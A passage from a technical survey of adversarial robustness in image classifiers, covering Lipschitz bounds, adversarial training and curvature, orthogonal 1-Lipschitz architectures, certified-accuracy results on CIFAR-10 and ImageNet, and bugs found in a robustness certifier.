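which never exceeds the product bound. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the linear parts cancel and the bound is 1, which is exact. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), it is 2, no better than the product bound. On their trained MNIST network, the average bound for a pair of classes was 64 with LipLT and 266 with the product of layer norms. Multiplying the product bound for the whole logit vector by √2 gave 2,760.

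They certified 63.4% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier method they list. PGD accuracy at that radius was 88.0%, so the true share of robust images is between these two figures, 63.4% and 88.0%. On CIFAR-10, they certified 64.2% at a radius of 36/255, slightly more than the 63.8% of a much larger 1-Lipschitz network. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they certified 18.0%, compared with 23.4% for the best alternative they list, although they describe their results as on par with the state of the art.

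These results do not compete directly with adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. That budget allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10, while an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is about 0.14. Fazlyab and colleagues acknowledge that bounding every pair of classes takes a lot of computation when the network is very deep or there are many classes.

### Why fixed budgets persisted

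MMA and DyART are closer to standard adversarial training than one would expect from their objectives. Both use an iterative attack to find a perturbed image and then train the network to give it the true label, but each image has its own perturbation size. This addresses a real defect, since Ding and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both showed that a fixed budget can fail to help vulnerable images or make them more vulnerable. But a better balance of robustness across budgets does little to improve results on a benchmark that uses only a budget of 8/255.

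The searches also take a lot of computation. DyART runs 20 steps of FAB for each image, and Brooks and colleagues limited their first search for good settings to three epochs of DyART for this reason. Extra data improved robust accuracy much more than the new objective did. When Xu and colleagues added images from a generative model, DyART's robust accuracy at 8/255 rose 9.2 points, from 54.7% to 63.9%, whereas its gain over fixed-budget training was 1.5 points.

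*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) instead uses margins after training, to detect adversarial examples. An adversarial example made with a budget ε must lie within ε of the decision boundary. If the logit margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, the example's margin is at most Lε, whichever attack produced it. A detector can therefore flag every input with a margin of Lε or less. It also flags unmodified images with small margins, so training that enlarges those margins reduces false alarms.

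## What adversarial training does to smoothness

Adversarial training only requires the loss to stay low on perturbed images and sets no limit on the network's slope. For very small perturbations, this is almost the same as penalising the gradient of the loss. At the perturbation sizes used in practice, it also makes the loss less curved near the data, which a gradient penalty alone does not guarantee.

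### The first-order link

Let ℒ(x) be the training loss at an image x with its true label. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about ⟨∇ℒ(x), δ⟩, and the largest such change within an ℓp budget ε is ε times the gradient's dual norm. Hence

max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of [ℒ(x) + ⟨∇ℒ(x), δ⟩] = ℒ(x) + ε‖∇ℒ(x)‖_q.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the maximising δ is the step taken by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). In *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*, Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) use this argument to interpret one-step adversarial training as a penalty on the average gradient norm over the training images. They distinguish this from a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, since a network with a low average gradient norm can still be very steep in places.

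The equation is exact for the linearised loss, but the true loss can be very different. Suppose there are two classes, and the true class's logit leads by 3 at an image. The lead falls at a constant rate of 100 in the worst direction. With a budget of 0.05, an attacker brings the lead down to −2, and the loss rises to 2.13. The linearised loss reaches only 0.29, because the softmax is nearly saturated at the image, so the loss starts out almost flat.

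Doubling all the logits leaves the decision boundary in place. It raises the true worst-case loss to 4.02 but lowers the linearised estimate to 0.03. A network trained with a gradient penalty can therefore reduce its objective by scaling up its logits, much as in defensive distillation. An attack that crosses the boundary will show that the network is no more robust.

### What curvature adds

The second-order approximation uses the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input:

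ℒ(x + δ) ≈ ℒ(x) + ⟨∇ℒ(x), δ⟩ + ½ δᵀHδ.

If the largest eigenvalue of H is ν > 0, the last term, the curvature term, adds at most νε²/2 within a Euclidean distance ε. It grows in proportion to ε², while the gradient term grows in proportion to ε, so curvature dominates when ε is large enough.

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, divide the spectral norm of the Hessian by the gradient norm to get a "normalised curvature" that doesn't change when the loss is multiplied by a constant. On CIFAR-100 test images, it averaged 271 for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 64 for an adversarially trained one. With these values, the curvature term can exceed the gradient term beyond distances of about 0.007 and 0.03 respectively. These distances are rough because the second derivatives may change over that range, but both are well below the perturbation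 budgets of up to 0.2 that they tested.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how curvature affects the distance to the boundary. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the prediction. If the quadratic approximation is exact, the formula from the second-order version of CLEVER, applied to the loss instead of the logit lead, gives a lower bound on the distance:

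(−‖∇ℒ‖ + √(‖∇ℒ‖² + 2νc))/ν.

With a gradient norm of 1 and c = 1, the bound approaches 1 as the curvature ν approaches 0, and it falls to 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.25 at ν = 24. The bound equals the true distance when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between these two directions rose from 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning to 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

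The softmax may explain part of this alignment. In the two-class example, the logits are linear, so all of the loss's curvature comes from the softmax, and it lies along the gradient. If adversarial training makes the logits more linear, more of the remaining curvature would come from the softmax and lie along the gradient.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) shows that a bound on curvature throughout the input space turns the approximation into a guarantee. Suppose the lead is 1 at an image, its gradient norm there is 1, and its global Lipschitz constant is 10. The Lipschitz constant certifies a radius of 0.1. A curvature bound of 40, meaning that the gradient changes by at most 40 per unit of distance, certifies a radius of 0.2. With these numbers, any curvature bound below 180 certifies a larger radius than the Lipschitz constant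 does. The method requires continuously differentiable networks, which excludes ReLU networks.

### Curvature before and after adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli's group measured curvature in ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. A ReLU network's logits have zero second derivatives within a linear region, so the group estimated the Hessian from the change in the loss gradient over a finite step. They averaged the sorted eigenvalues over 100 test images. Only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large in the ordinary networks. Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, greatly reduced them.

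A more linear loss also makes weak attacks nearly as effective as strong ones. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the original CIFAR-10 network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After fine-tuning, it kept 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured linearity over the whole budget. Their measure is the largest error of the linear approximation:

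γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of |ℒ(x + δ) − ℒ(x) − ⟨∇ℒ(x), δ⟩|.

By the triangle inequality, a perturbation δ within the budget changes the loss by at most |⟨∇ℒ(x), δ⟩| + γ(ε, x). This bound holds exactly, unlike the quadratic approximation, but computing γ requires a search that may miss the maximum.

They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using PGD attacks with different numbers of steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10 on the training images, and accuracy under their strongest attack was zero. For comparison, guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy about 46%. Adversarial training therefore made the loss locally linear only when the training attack was strong enough.

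### Catastrophic overfitting

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked single-step training as it failed. FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the loss gradient is constant throughout the permitted region. They measured how close the gradient is to constant by comparing the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point in the region around it. The average cosine between the two, which they call gradient alignment, is 1 if the loss is locally linear.

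In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM perturbations of size 8/255. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Then accuracy under PGD suddenly fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment collapsed at the same time. This failure is known as catastrophic overfitting.

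The two accuracies can move in opposite directions. Suppose the true class leads by 1 at an image, trails by 1 halfway to the edge of the budget, and leads by 1 again at the edge. FGSM steps straight to the edge, where the image is still classified correctly, but an attack with smaller steps can stop halfway and succeed. Single-step training computes the loss only at the edge, so it does not penalise the dip. A single convolutional filter can be enough to make a network this nonlinear.

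Earlier researchers found that starting FGSM from a random point delayed the failure, and attributed this to more varied training examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation by forcing every PGD training example to a corner of the permitted region, where each pixel changes by the maximum amount allowed. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety within the region made no difference.

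One explanation for why a random start helps FGSM training is that it shortens the average perturbation, keeping it where the linear approximation is more accurate. At a budget of 8/255, the recommended random start gives perturbations about as long as those of plain FGSM with steps of 7/255. Plain FGSM with that smaller step reached 45.4% robust accuracy with early stopping, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for plain FGSM with the full 8/255 step. But the random start only raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

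Directly encouraging linearity is more reliable. The GradAlign penalty raises gradient alignment during FGSM training. It prevented robust accuracy from collapsing at the larger budgets tested and brought it close to that of ten-step PGD training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) instead penalises the error of the linear approximation at the FGSM point.

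### A penalty on the Jacobian near the data

The first-order link concerns the gradient of the scalar loss. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) relates adversarial training to the Jacobian of all the logits.

Within one linear region of a ReLU network, a perturbation δ changes the logits by exactly Jδ, where J is the Jacobian at the image. An attack that maximises the Euclidean change in the logits under an ℓ2 budget ε can therefore move them by at most ε‖J‖₂. Each step of this attack multiplies the current perturbation by J and then by Jᵀ, as power iteration does, and the attack becomes identical to power iteration as the step size grows without limit. In that limit, training against the attack is equivalent to penalising the Jacobian norm at the training images. The same equivalence holds for other combinations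 of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms on the input and output.

Practical adversarial training meets none of these conditions exactly, since it usually uses cross-entropy, takes finite steps and crosses many linear regions. Roth and colleagues therefore compared the two methods experimentally, mainly on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. They set the strength of each penalty so that the penalized network matched the adversarially trained network's accuracy on unmodified images.

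Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty both greatly reduced the singular values of the Jacobian from the input to the last hidden layer, and they made networks equally robust to a ten-step attack. Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on the layer norms hardly changed the singular values and did not substantially improve robustness. This fits the earlier evidence that the product bound poorly predicts slopes near the data.

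Roth and colleagues also use power iteration to explain why input-gradient penalties are weaker. A single loss gradient corresponds to one step of power iteration, which usually gives a poor estimate of the direction that J stretches most.

### Flat near the images, unchanged far away

In the ordinary network, the Jacobian's largest singular value rose within a short distance of a test image. In the adversarially trained network, it stayed low out to roughly the perturbation budget used in training, even in adversarial directions, and the linear approximation remained accurate over the same distance.

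Roth and colleagues added noise to test images and to points drawn uniformly from the input space, then counted how many ReLUs kept the same state. Adversarial training enlarged the linear regions around test images but had no effect on those around the random points. These counts, like Novak and colleagues' counts of ReLU switches, do not measure steepness, so they don't show how the size of gradients near the data compares with their size far away. But ordinary adversarial training does not directly encourage the network to become flatter in regions that contain none of its perturbed images.

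The global Lipschitz constant can therefore stay large while adversarial training makes the network much less sensitive near images. This is consistent with the large layer norms that Liang and Huang found in adversarially trained networks.

Even near the data, flatness at training images may not carry over to new ones. Srinivas and colleagues report that gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times larger on CIFAR-100 test images than on training images, both in an ordinary network and in networks trained with gradient or curvature penalties. Normalised curvature, the ratio of the Hessian norm to the gradient norm, barely differed between the two sets. More confident predictions on the training images may explain both results, because confidence shrinks the loss gradient and the Hessian by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The comparison did not include an adversarially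 trained network.

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that smooth regression functions that fit noisy labels too closely must have a gap between their robustness on training data and on test data. If the squared training error is R and the Lipschitz constant is L, perturbations of size ρ can raise the training error to at most (√R + Lρ)². The test error cannot fall below the variance of the label noise. With R = 0.01, Lρ = 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the robust training error is at most 0.04, while the robust test error is at least 0.1.

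### How far penalties get

If adversarial training works by making the loss flatter and more linear, training for those properties directly should give similar robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this with CURE, which penalises the squared change in the loss gradient over a short step in the FGSM direction. They used it to fine-tune ordinary networks for 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose from zero to 36.3% for ResNet-18 and 41.4% for a wide residual network. Adversarial training reached 43.7% and 45.8% on the same architectures.

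They conclude that adversarially trained networks are robust because their curvature is lower. However, a network can also reduce the CURE penalty by making all its gradients smaller. The CIFAR-100 experiments by Srinivas and colleagues better separate the effect of lower curvature from that of smaller gradients. Their low-curvature networks use smooth activations, limits on the layers' slopes and a curvature penalty, but no direct penalty on the loss gradient. The table gives average gradient norms and normalised curvatures on test images, and accuracy in percent under PGD with two ℓ2 budgets.

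| Training method | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6 | 16.1 |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7 | 17.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1 | 38.1 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3 | 39.0 |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4 | 42.7 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7 | 45.0 |

Reducing curvature to about a quarter of its original value while leaving the gradients large added less than two points at a budget of 0.2. The gradient penalty added 22 points, about three quarters of the gain from adversarial training, and reducing curvature as well added nearly five more. CURE reduced the gradient norm as much as the gradient penalty did, so its success is not evidence that reducing curvature alone works.

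These results also help reconcile the paper that introduced FGSM, which attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear, with the finding by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that linearity helps. A linear function with a steep slope is still easy to attack. Linearity keeps the slope from increasing between the image and the edge of the perturbation budget, so it protects a network only if the slope at the image is already small.

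The gradient penalty trailed adversarial training by 0.9 points at a budget of 0.05 and by 6.9 points at 0.2, as expected from a first-order approximation. Even a budget of 0.2, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, changes each value by less than 1/255. These figures also come from PGD rather than a stronger set of attacks, so they do not show that gradient penalties match adversarial training at 8/255.

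Qin and colleagues have the best penalty result at that larger budget. Their method searches for the perturbation that most violates the linear approximation, then penalises both γ and the change in loss predicted by the gradient. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network trained this way reached 52.8% robust accuracy, compared with 49.8% for adversarial training and 50.5% for TRADES under the same strong attack. The version of CURE they trained reached 45.5%.

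The theory suggests that penalizing γ alone could be enough. Cross-entropy curves as the logits move, so if the loss stays linear in every direction, the logits can change only a little. Robust accuracy was 44.5% with a penalty on γ alone and a two-step search, compared with zero for two-step adversarial training.

On ImageNet at 4/255, the full method reached 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, when evaluated on 1,000 images. Training took 7 hours instead of 36, partly because the method used two search steps while adversarial training used 30. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with four steps had been almost as good as with 16, so a baseline with fewer steps might have narrowed the difference in training time. At 16/255, both methods fell to about 6%.

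Andriushchenko and Flammarion dispute that such penalties improve on standard adversarial training, and say the linearity search takes about as much computation as PGD training. The method also differs greatly from a simple gradient penalty, because it searches the region around each image much as an attack does.

Later measurements on ImageNet show the same ordering for linearity. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) sampled random points near 10,000 validation images and compared the loss at those points with the loss between them. Both a gradient penalty and adversarial training reduced the deviation from linearity by about two orders of magnitude. Adversarial training reduced it significantly further, which the paper links to the greater robustness of adversarially trained models.

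## Networks built with a fixed Lipschitz constant

Adversarial training flattens a network near its training images, but the network's global Lipschitz constant remains unknown and may be very large. Another approach is to fix the constant before training. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and an image with logit margin M has a certified radius of M/√2.

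For ResNet50, the same product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the steepest sampled slope. It is much tighter here because the layers are chosen so that multiplying their norms overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant only slightly.

### Why orthogonal layers keep the product bound tight

Orthogonal matrices avoid the misalignment between layers that loosens the product bound, because they treat all directions alike. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, and Luo and colleagues prove in one line that it preserves every distance:

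‖Q(x − y)‖² = (x − y)ᵀQᵀQ(x − y) = ‖x − y‖².

The singular values of an orthogonal matrix Q all equal 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so for a hundred of them in a row, the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant are both 1. The remaining losses come from the activation functions and from layers with fewer outputs than inputs, which necessarily discard some directions.

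Spectral normalisation, which only divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, does not have this effect. It turns the earlier pair diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) into diag(1, 0.01) and diag(0.01, 1). The product bound of 1 is valid, but the two layers together shrink every vector to a hundredth of its length. The logit margins shrink too, so the certified radii computed from this bound are a hundred times smaller than the true constant would allow.

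### Penalties that push weights towards orthogonality

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix W. Brau and colleagues write it as

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²,

which is zero when the columns of W have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. With β and the learning rate both set to 1/2, a gradient step on this penalty replaces each singular value σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. The steps are the same as those of an older algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix.

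Running that algorithm to convergence after every weight update would take too much computation, so training runs only a few steps of it each time, and the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality. The layers end up close to orthogonal, with no guarantee of how close. If each of fifty layers has a norm of 1.02, the product of the norms is about 2.7. Khan and colleagues, who penalize slopes between sampled points, likewise measured how often their trained networks still violated the constraint.

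### The Cayley transform on a 2×2 matrix

A parameterisation removes the conflict between the penalty and the loss. The optimiser adjusts a matrix θ of unconstrained numbers, and a fixed formula converts θ into a weight matrix W whose norm is at most 1 whatever θ is. The Cayley transform, which Trockman and Kolter applied to convolutional networks in 2021, always produces an orthogonal W. Here is the calculation for θ = [3, 1; 0.5, −2], with a semicolon between the rows:

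1. Subtract the transpose. A = θ − θᵀ = [0, 0.5; −0.5, 0]. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is −A.
2. Form I − A = [1, −0.5; 0.5, 1] and I + A = [1, 0.5; −0.5, 1].
3. Invert the second matrix, which gives (I + A)⁻¹ = [0.8, −0.4; 0.4, 0.8].
4. Multiply. W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6].

Both columns of W have length 1 and are at right angles, so W rotates the plane by about 53°. For example, it moves the vector (1, 2) to (−1, 2), and both have length √5. The difference between the two off-diagonal entries of θ sets the angle, and the diagonal entries have no effect. W is therefore a rotation whatever the values in θ, so gradient descent can change θ freely without affecting the layer's Lipschitz constant.

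The same formula works for a matrix of any size. I + A always has an inverse, and since I − A and I + A can be multiplied in either order,

WᵀW = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I.

Luo and colleagues note that the transform cannot produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1. In the plane, this excludes the half-turn and every reflection. Another parameterisation uses the matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + …, which includes the half-turn but still no reflections. In practice, the series has to be cut off after finitely many terms, and large entries in A require many more of them. If the off-diagonal entries are 2 and −2, for example, stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix that stretches every vector by a factor of 2.24.

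The network makes a convolution with wrap-around edges orthogonal by applying the Cayley transform to each of the small matrices that the Fourier transform produces. The resulting filter is as large as the image, so the network applies it in frequency space, which adds a Fourier transform and its inverse to every layer. BRONet, a 2025 network by Lai and colleagues, also works in frequency space but builds its orthogonal matrices from reflections.

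### Almost-orthogonal and residual layers

An almost-orthogonal layer avoids both the matrix inverse and the series. It divides column i of θ by the square root of

D_i = Σ_j |(θᵀθ)_ij|,

where (θᵀθ)_ij is the inner product of columns i and j. If the columns are already at right angles, D_i is the squared length of column i, and the division simply gives every column a length of 1. Otherwise D_i is larger and shrinks the column further. Since 2v_i·v_j is never more than v_i² + v_j², any vector v satisfies

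‖θv‖² ≤ Σ_i D_i v_i²,

and it follows that the rescaled matrix has a norm of at most 1.

The SLL layer, which Araujo and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the same D_i in a residual block. In its simplest form, with D as the diagonal matrix of the D_i, it computes

f(x) = x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b).

The usual bound for a residual block, 1 plus the constant of the added part, would give at least 1 here and often much more. But the subtraction keeps the true constant at or below 1. Suppose x changes by d, so the inputs to the ReLUs change by u = θᵀd and their outputs by a. Then

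‖d − 2θD⁻¹a‖² = ‖d‖² − 4Σ_i a_i u_i/D_i + 4‖θD⁻¹a‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − 4Σ_i a_i(u_i − a_i)/D_i ≤ ‖d‖².

The first inequality is the one for ‖θv‖², with v = D⁻¹a. The second uses the fact that a_i(u_i − a_i) is never negative for a ReLU. LipSDP is based on the same fact.

Neither kind of layer has to be orthogonal, so the product bound could be loose again. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports experiments in which both kinds become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

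### Optimising over orthogonal matrices

Hu and colleagues do without the unconstrained θ and keep W itself orthogonal throughout training. An ordinary gradient step would add a matrix to W and destroy its orthogonality. Their optimiser uses the gradient to compute a small skew-symmetric matrix A and then multiplies:

W_new = W · exp(A).

Since exp(A) is orthogonal, W_new is too. With a small learning rate, A is small, and I + A + A²/2 closely approximates exp(A). The optimiser uses these three terms when the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05 and adds more terms for larger steps. For a 2×2 matrix at that limit, each step stretches vectors by 2 parts in 10 million, but 10,000 such steps would add up to 0.2%. To correct this accumulated error, the optimiser replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of every epoch.

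This method applies to matrices but not directly to convolution filters. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no learned spatial filters. It shifts some channels by one position in each direction and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels before and after. This takes so little extra computation that Hu and colleagues could train networks with up to two billion parameters, while most earlier certified networks had at most 32 million.

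### The objection to ReLU

With orthogonal weights, the activation function is the main source of loss. Huster and colleagues (2018) and Anil and colleagues (2019) argued that a ReLU network whose layers all have norm at most 1 cannot represent even |x|.

The proof is short for one hidden layer. Let the hidden units have input weights w_i and output weights v_i, where the vectors w and v have length at most 1. The slope at x is the sum of v_i·w_i over the active units. Moving from left of zero to right of zero switches some units on or off, which changes the slope by at most Σ|v_i·w_i|, and this sum is at most 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The slope of |x| changes by 2, from −1 to 1, so the steepest version the network can represent is |x|/2.

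Adding layers does not make the full slope possible. For the slope to be 1, a change in the input must keep its whole length through every layer, so no ReLU can remove any part of it. If this holds on both sides of zero, the ReLUs do not affect the slope, so it must be the same on both sides.

The loss of slope can reduce the certified radius. Suppose a classifier has to separate inputs with |x| > 1 from the rest, and its score is the difference between the two class outputs. The input x = 3 is at distance 2 from the boundary. The score |x| − 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and certifies the full distance. The score (|x| − 1)/2 has the same boundary, but a product bound of 1 certifies a radius of only 1. Its true constant of 1/2 would certify a radius of 2. The problem therefore comes from combining ReLUs with the product bound, and a tighter bound would avoid it.

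### Sorting activations and residual connections

Anil and colleagues' remedy was GroupSort, an activation function that splits a layer's units into small groups and sorts the values in each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it does not shorten the vector. A network can then compute |x| with two weight layers, both of norm 1. The first layer produces (x, −x)/√2, sorting turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the last layer takes the inner product with (1, −1)/√2. The output is |x|, with slopes of −1 and 1.

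They also proved that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function as closely as desired. Brau and colleagues point out that the proof measures distances in the ℓ∞ norm and does not carry over directly to ℓ2. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged. If it does this to half the channels, the operation is equivalent to sorting pairs, up to a rotation.

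Residual connections can also let ReLU networks avoid the problem. An SLL layer with a single weight of 1 and no offset computes x − 2ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. The skip connection carries the part of the signal that the ReLU removes. Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed, bounded region. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for networks with several outputs, such as classifiers with more than two classes. These theorems also don't establish whether training finds the approximating network.

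### Losses that produce useful radii

The standard test radius for 1-Lipschitz networks is 36/255, or 0.141, which requires a logit margin of √2 × 0.141, or about 0.2. Several training losses are designed specifically to produce this margin.

Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training lowers the true class's logit by √2·L·ε relative to the others before computing the cross-entropy, where ε is the desired radius. An image whose true class leads by exactly this margin then has the same loss as a tie would under ordinary cross-entropy.

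In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), Leino, Wang and Fredrikson built the certification requirement into the network as an extra class. In their GloRo networks, this class has a logit equal to the runner-up's plus √2·L·ε. For ε = 36/255 and L = 1, an image with top logits of 2.0 and 1.7 has an extra logit of 1.9, so the original prediction still has the highest logit and is certified. If the runner-up's logit rises to 1.9, the extra logit becomes 2.1 and the prediction is not certified. Training with ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including the extra one, favours predictions that are both correct and certified.

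Among later losses, one sets the handicap for each image according to its runner-up class, and BRONet's reduces the reward for widening margins that are already large.

Another common loss subtracts an offset from the true logit and divides all the logits by a temperature τ before the softmax. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out that dividing by τ has the same effect as multiplying the permitted Lipschitz constant by 1/τ. Rescaling the logits after training would not change any certified radius, but rescaling them during training changes which images still contribute much to the loss. At L = 1, few images can reach a margin that makes the cross-entropy small, so training keeps pushing all the margins up at the expense of accuracy. At L = 128, the loss is almost zero once an image is slightly past the boundary, so training does little to move the boundary further.

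Chiron and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different fixed values of L. The table gives percentages of test images. AutoAttack could perturb each image by up to 0.5 in ℓ2 norm.

| Permitted constant L | Accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
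| 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 |

With L = 32, more images withstood attacks of size 0.5 than were certified at 0.141. Unless AutoAttack missed many adversarial examples, the certified radii for this network are far too small, even though all its layers obey their constraints. This is probably because the network is much less steep near the images than its constant permits. A tight product bound for the weights does not ensure that the slope between an image and the decision boundary reaches that bound.

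LiST chooses L by calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. After each epoch, it finds the temperature that best calibrates the network on held-out images and divides L by that temperature. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10. Two experiments without an offset gave quite different certified accuracies, 34.5% and 25.8%. With an offset of 3, the certified accuracy was 63.1% and the ordinary accuracy 76.9%, much like the network with L fixed at 4, but the average calibration error was 1.2% instead of 13.5%.

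### Certified accuracy from 2021 to 2026

Hu and colleagues collected CIFAR-10 results from earlier papers and added their own. The first seven rows of the table are for networks trained only on the standard training images. The last three are for networks also trained on images from a generative model.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Certified at 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
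| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 |
| Almost-orthogonal (2022) | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| Cayley layers, generated images | 68 million | 86.7 | 77.7 | 54.3 |
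| BRONet layers, generated images | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |

Most of this progress seems to have come from training methods, architecture and data rather than the type of layer. BRONet was 9.2 points ahead of the 2021 Cayley network at 36/255, but the two types of layer differed by only 0.6 points in newer networks of equal size trained with generated images. Five other methods in the same comparison certified between 76.4% and 78.2%.

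Larger networks also do better, but on CIFAR-10 they need more data. Hu and colleagues found that making LipNeXt still larger raised its ordinary accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy, and that adding generated images fixed the drop. At the larger radius of 108/255, the almost-orthogonal network from 2022 still has the highest certified accuracy without extra data, though its ordinary accuracy is about 10 points lower than that of the smaller LipNeXt.

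On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 rose from 35.0% for LiResNet to 37.6% for BRONet and 41.2% for a LipNeXt with two billion parameters. BRONet reached 40.7% when generated images were added to its training data, so LipNeXt beat the best earlier result by half a percentage point. It used no extra data but had about 23 times as many parameters. At a radius of 1, certified accuracy was 22.4% for LipNeXt and 14.2% for LiResNet. In tests on 400 of the classes, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at this radius from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers brought no improvement.

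The main alternative for large networks is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Leino and colleagues note that certifying one image this way can take 100,000 samples, and that evaluations typically accept a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. In theory, a Lipschitz certificate has no such chance of error, but its correctness in practice depends on the program that computes it.

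### Wrong certificates from a correct theorem

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the reference code for GloRo networks. Each made the code certify predictions that an attacker could change.

Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness. They then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer, which leaves the Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. Because of a mistake in the rescaling step of power iteration, the certification code computed a far smaller constant for the network with small weights. The code reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that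 radius for 8,682 of the certified images. Someone could exploit this mistake to publish a fragile model that appears to be provably robust.

The code also certified any input whose logits were all equal, at every radius, even though such an input lies on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for one by gradient descent. The remaining flaw was that rounding reduced the computed Lipschitz constant to zero for networks with extremely small weights.

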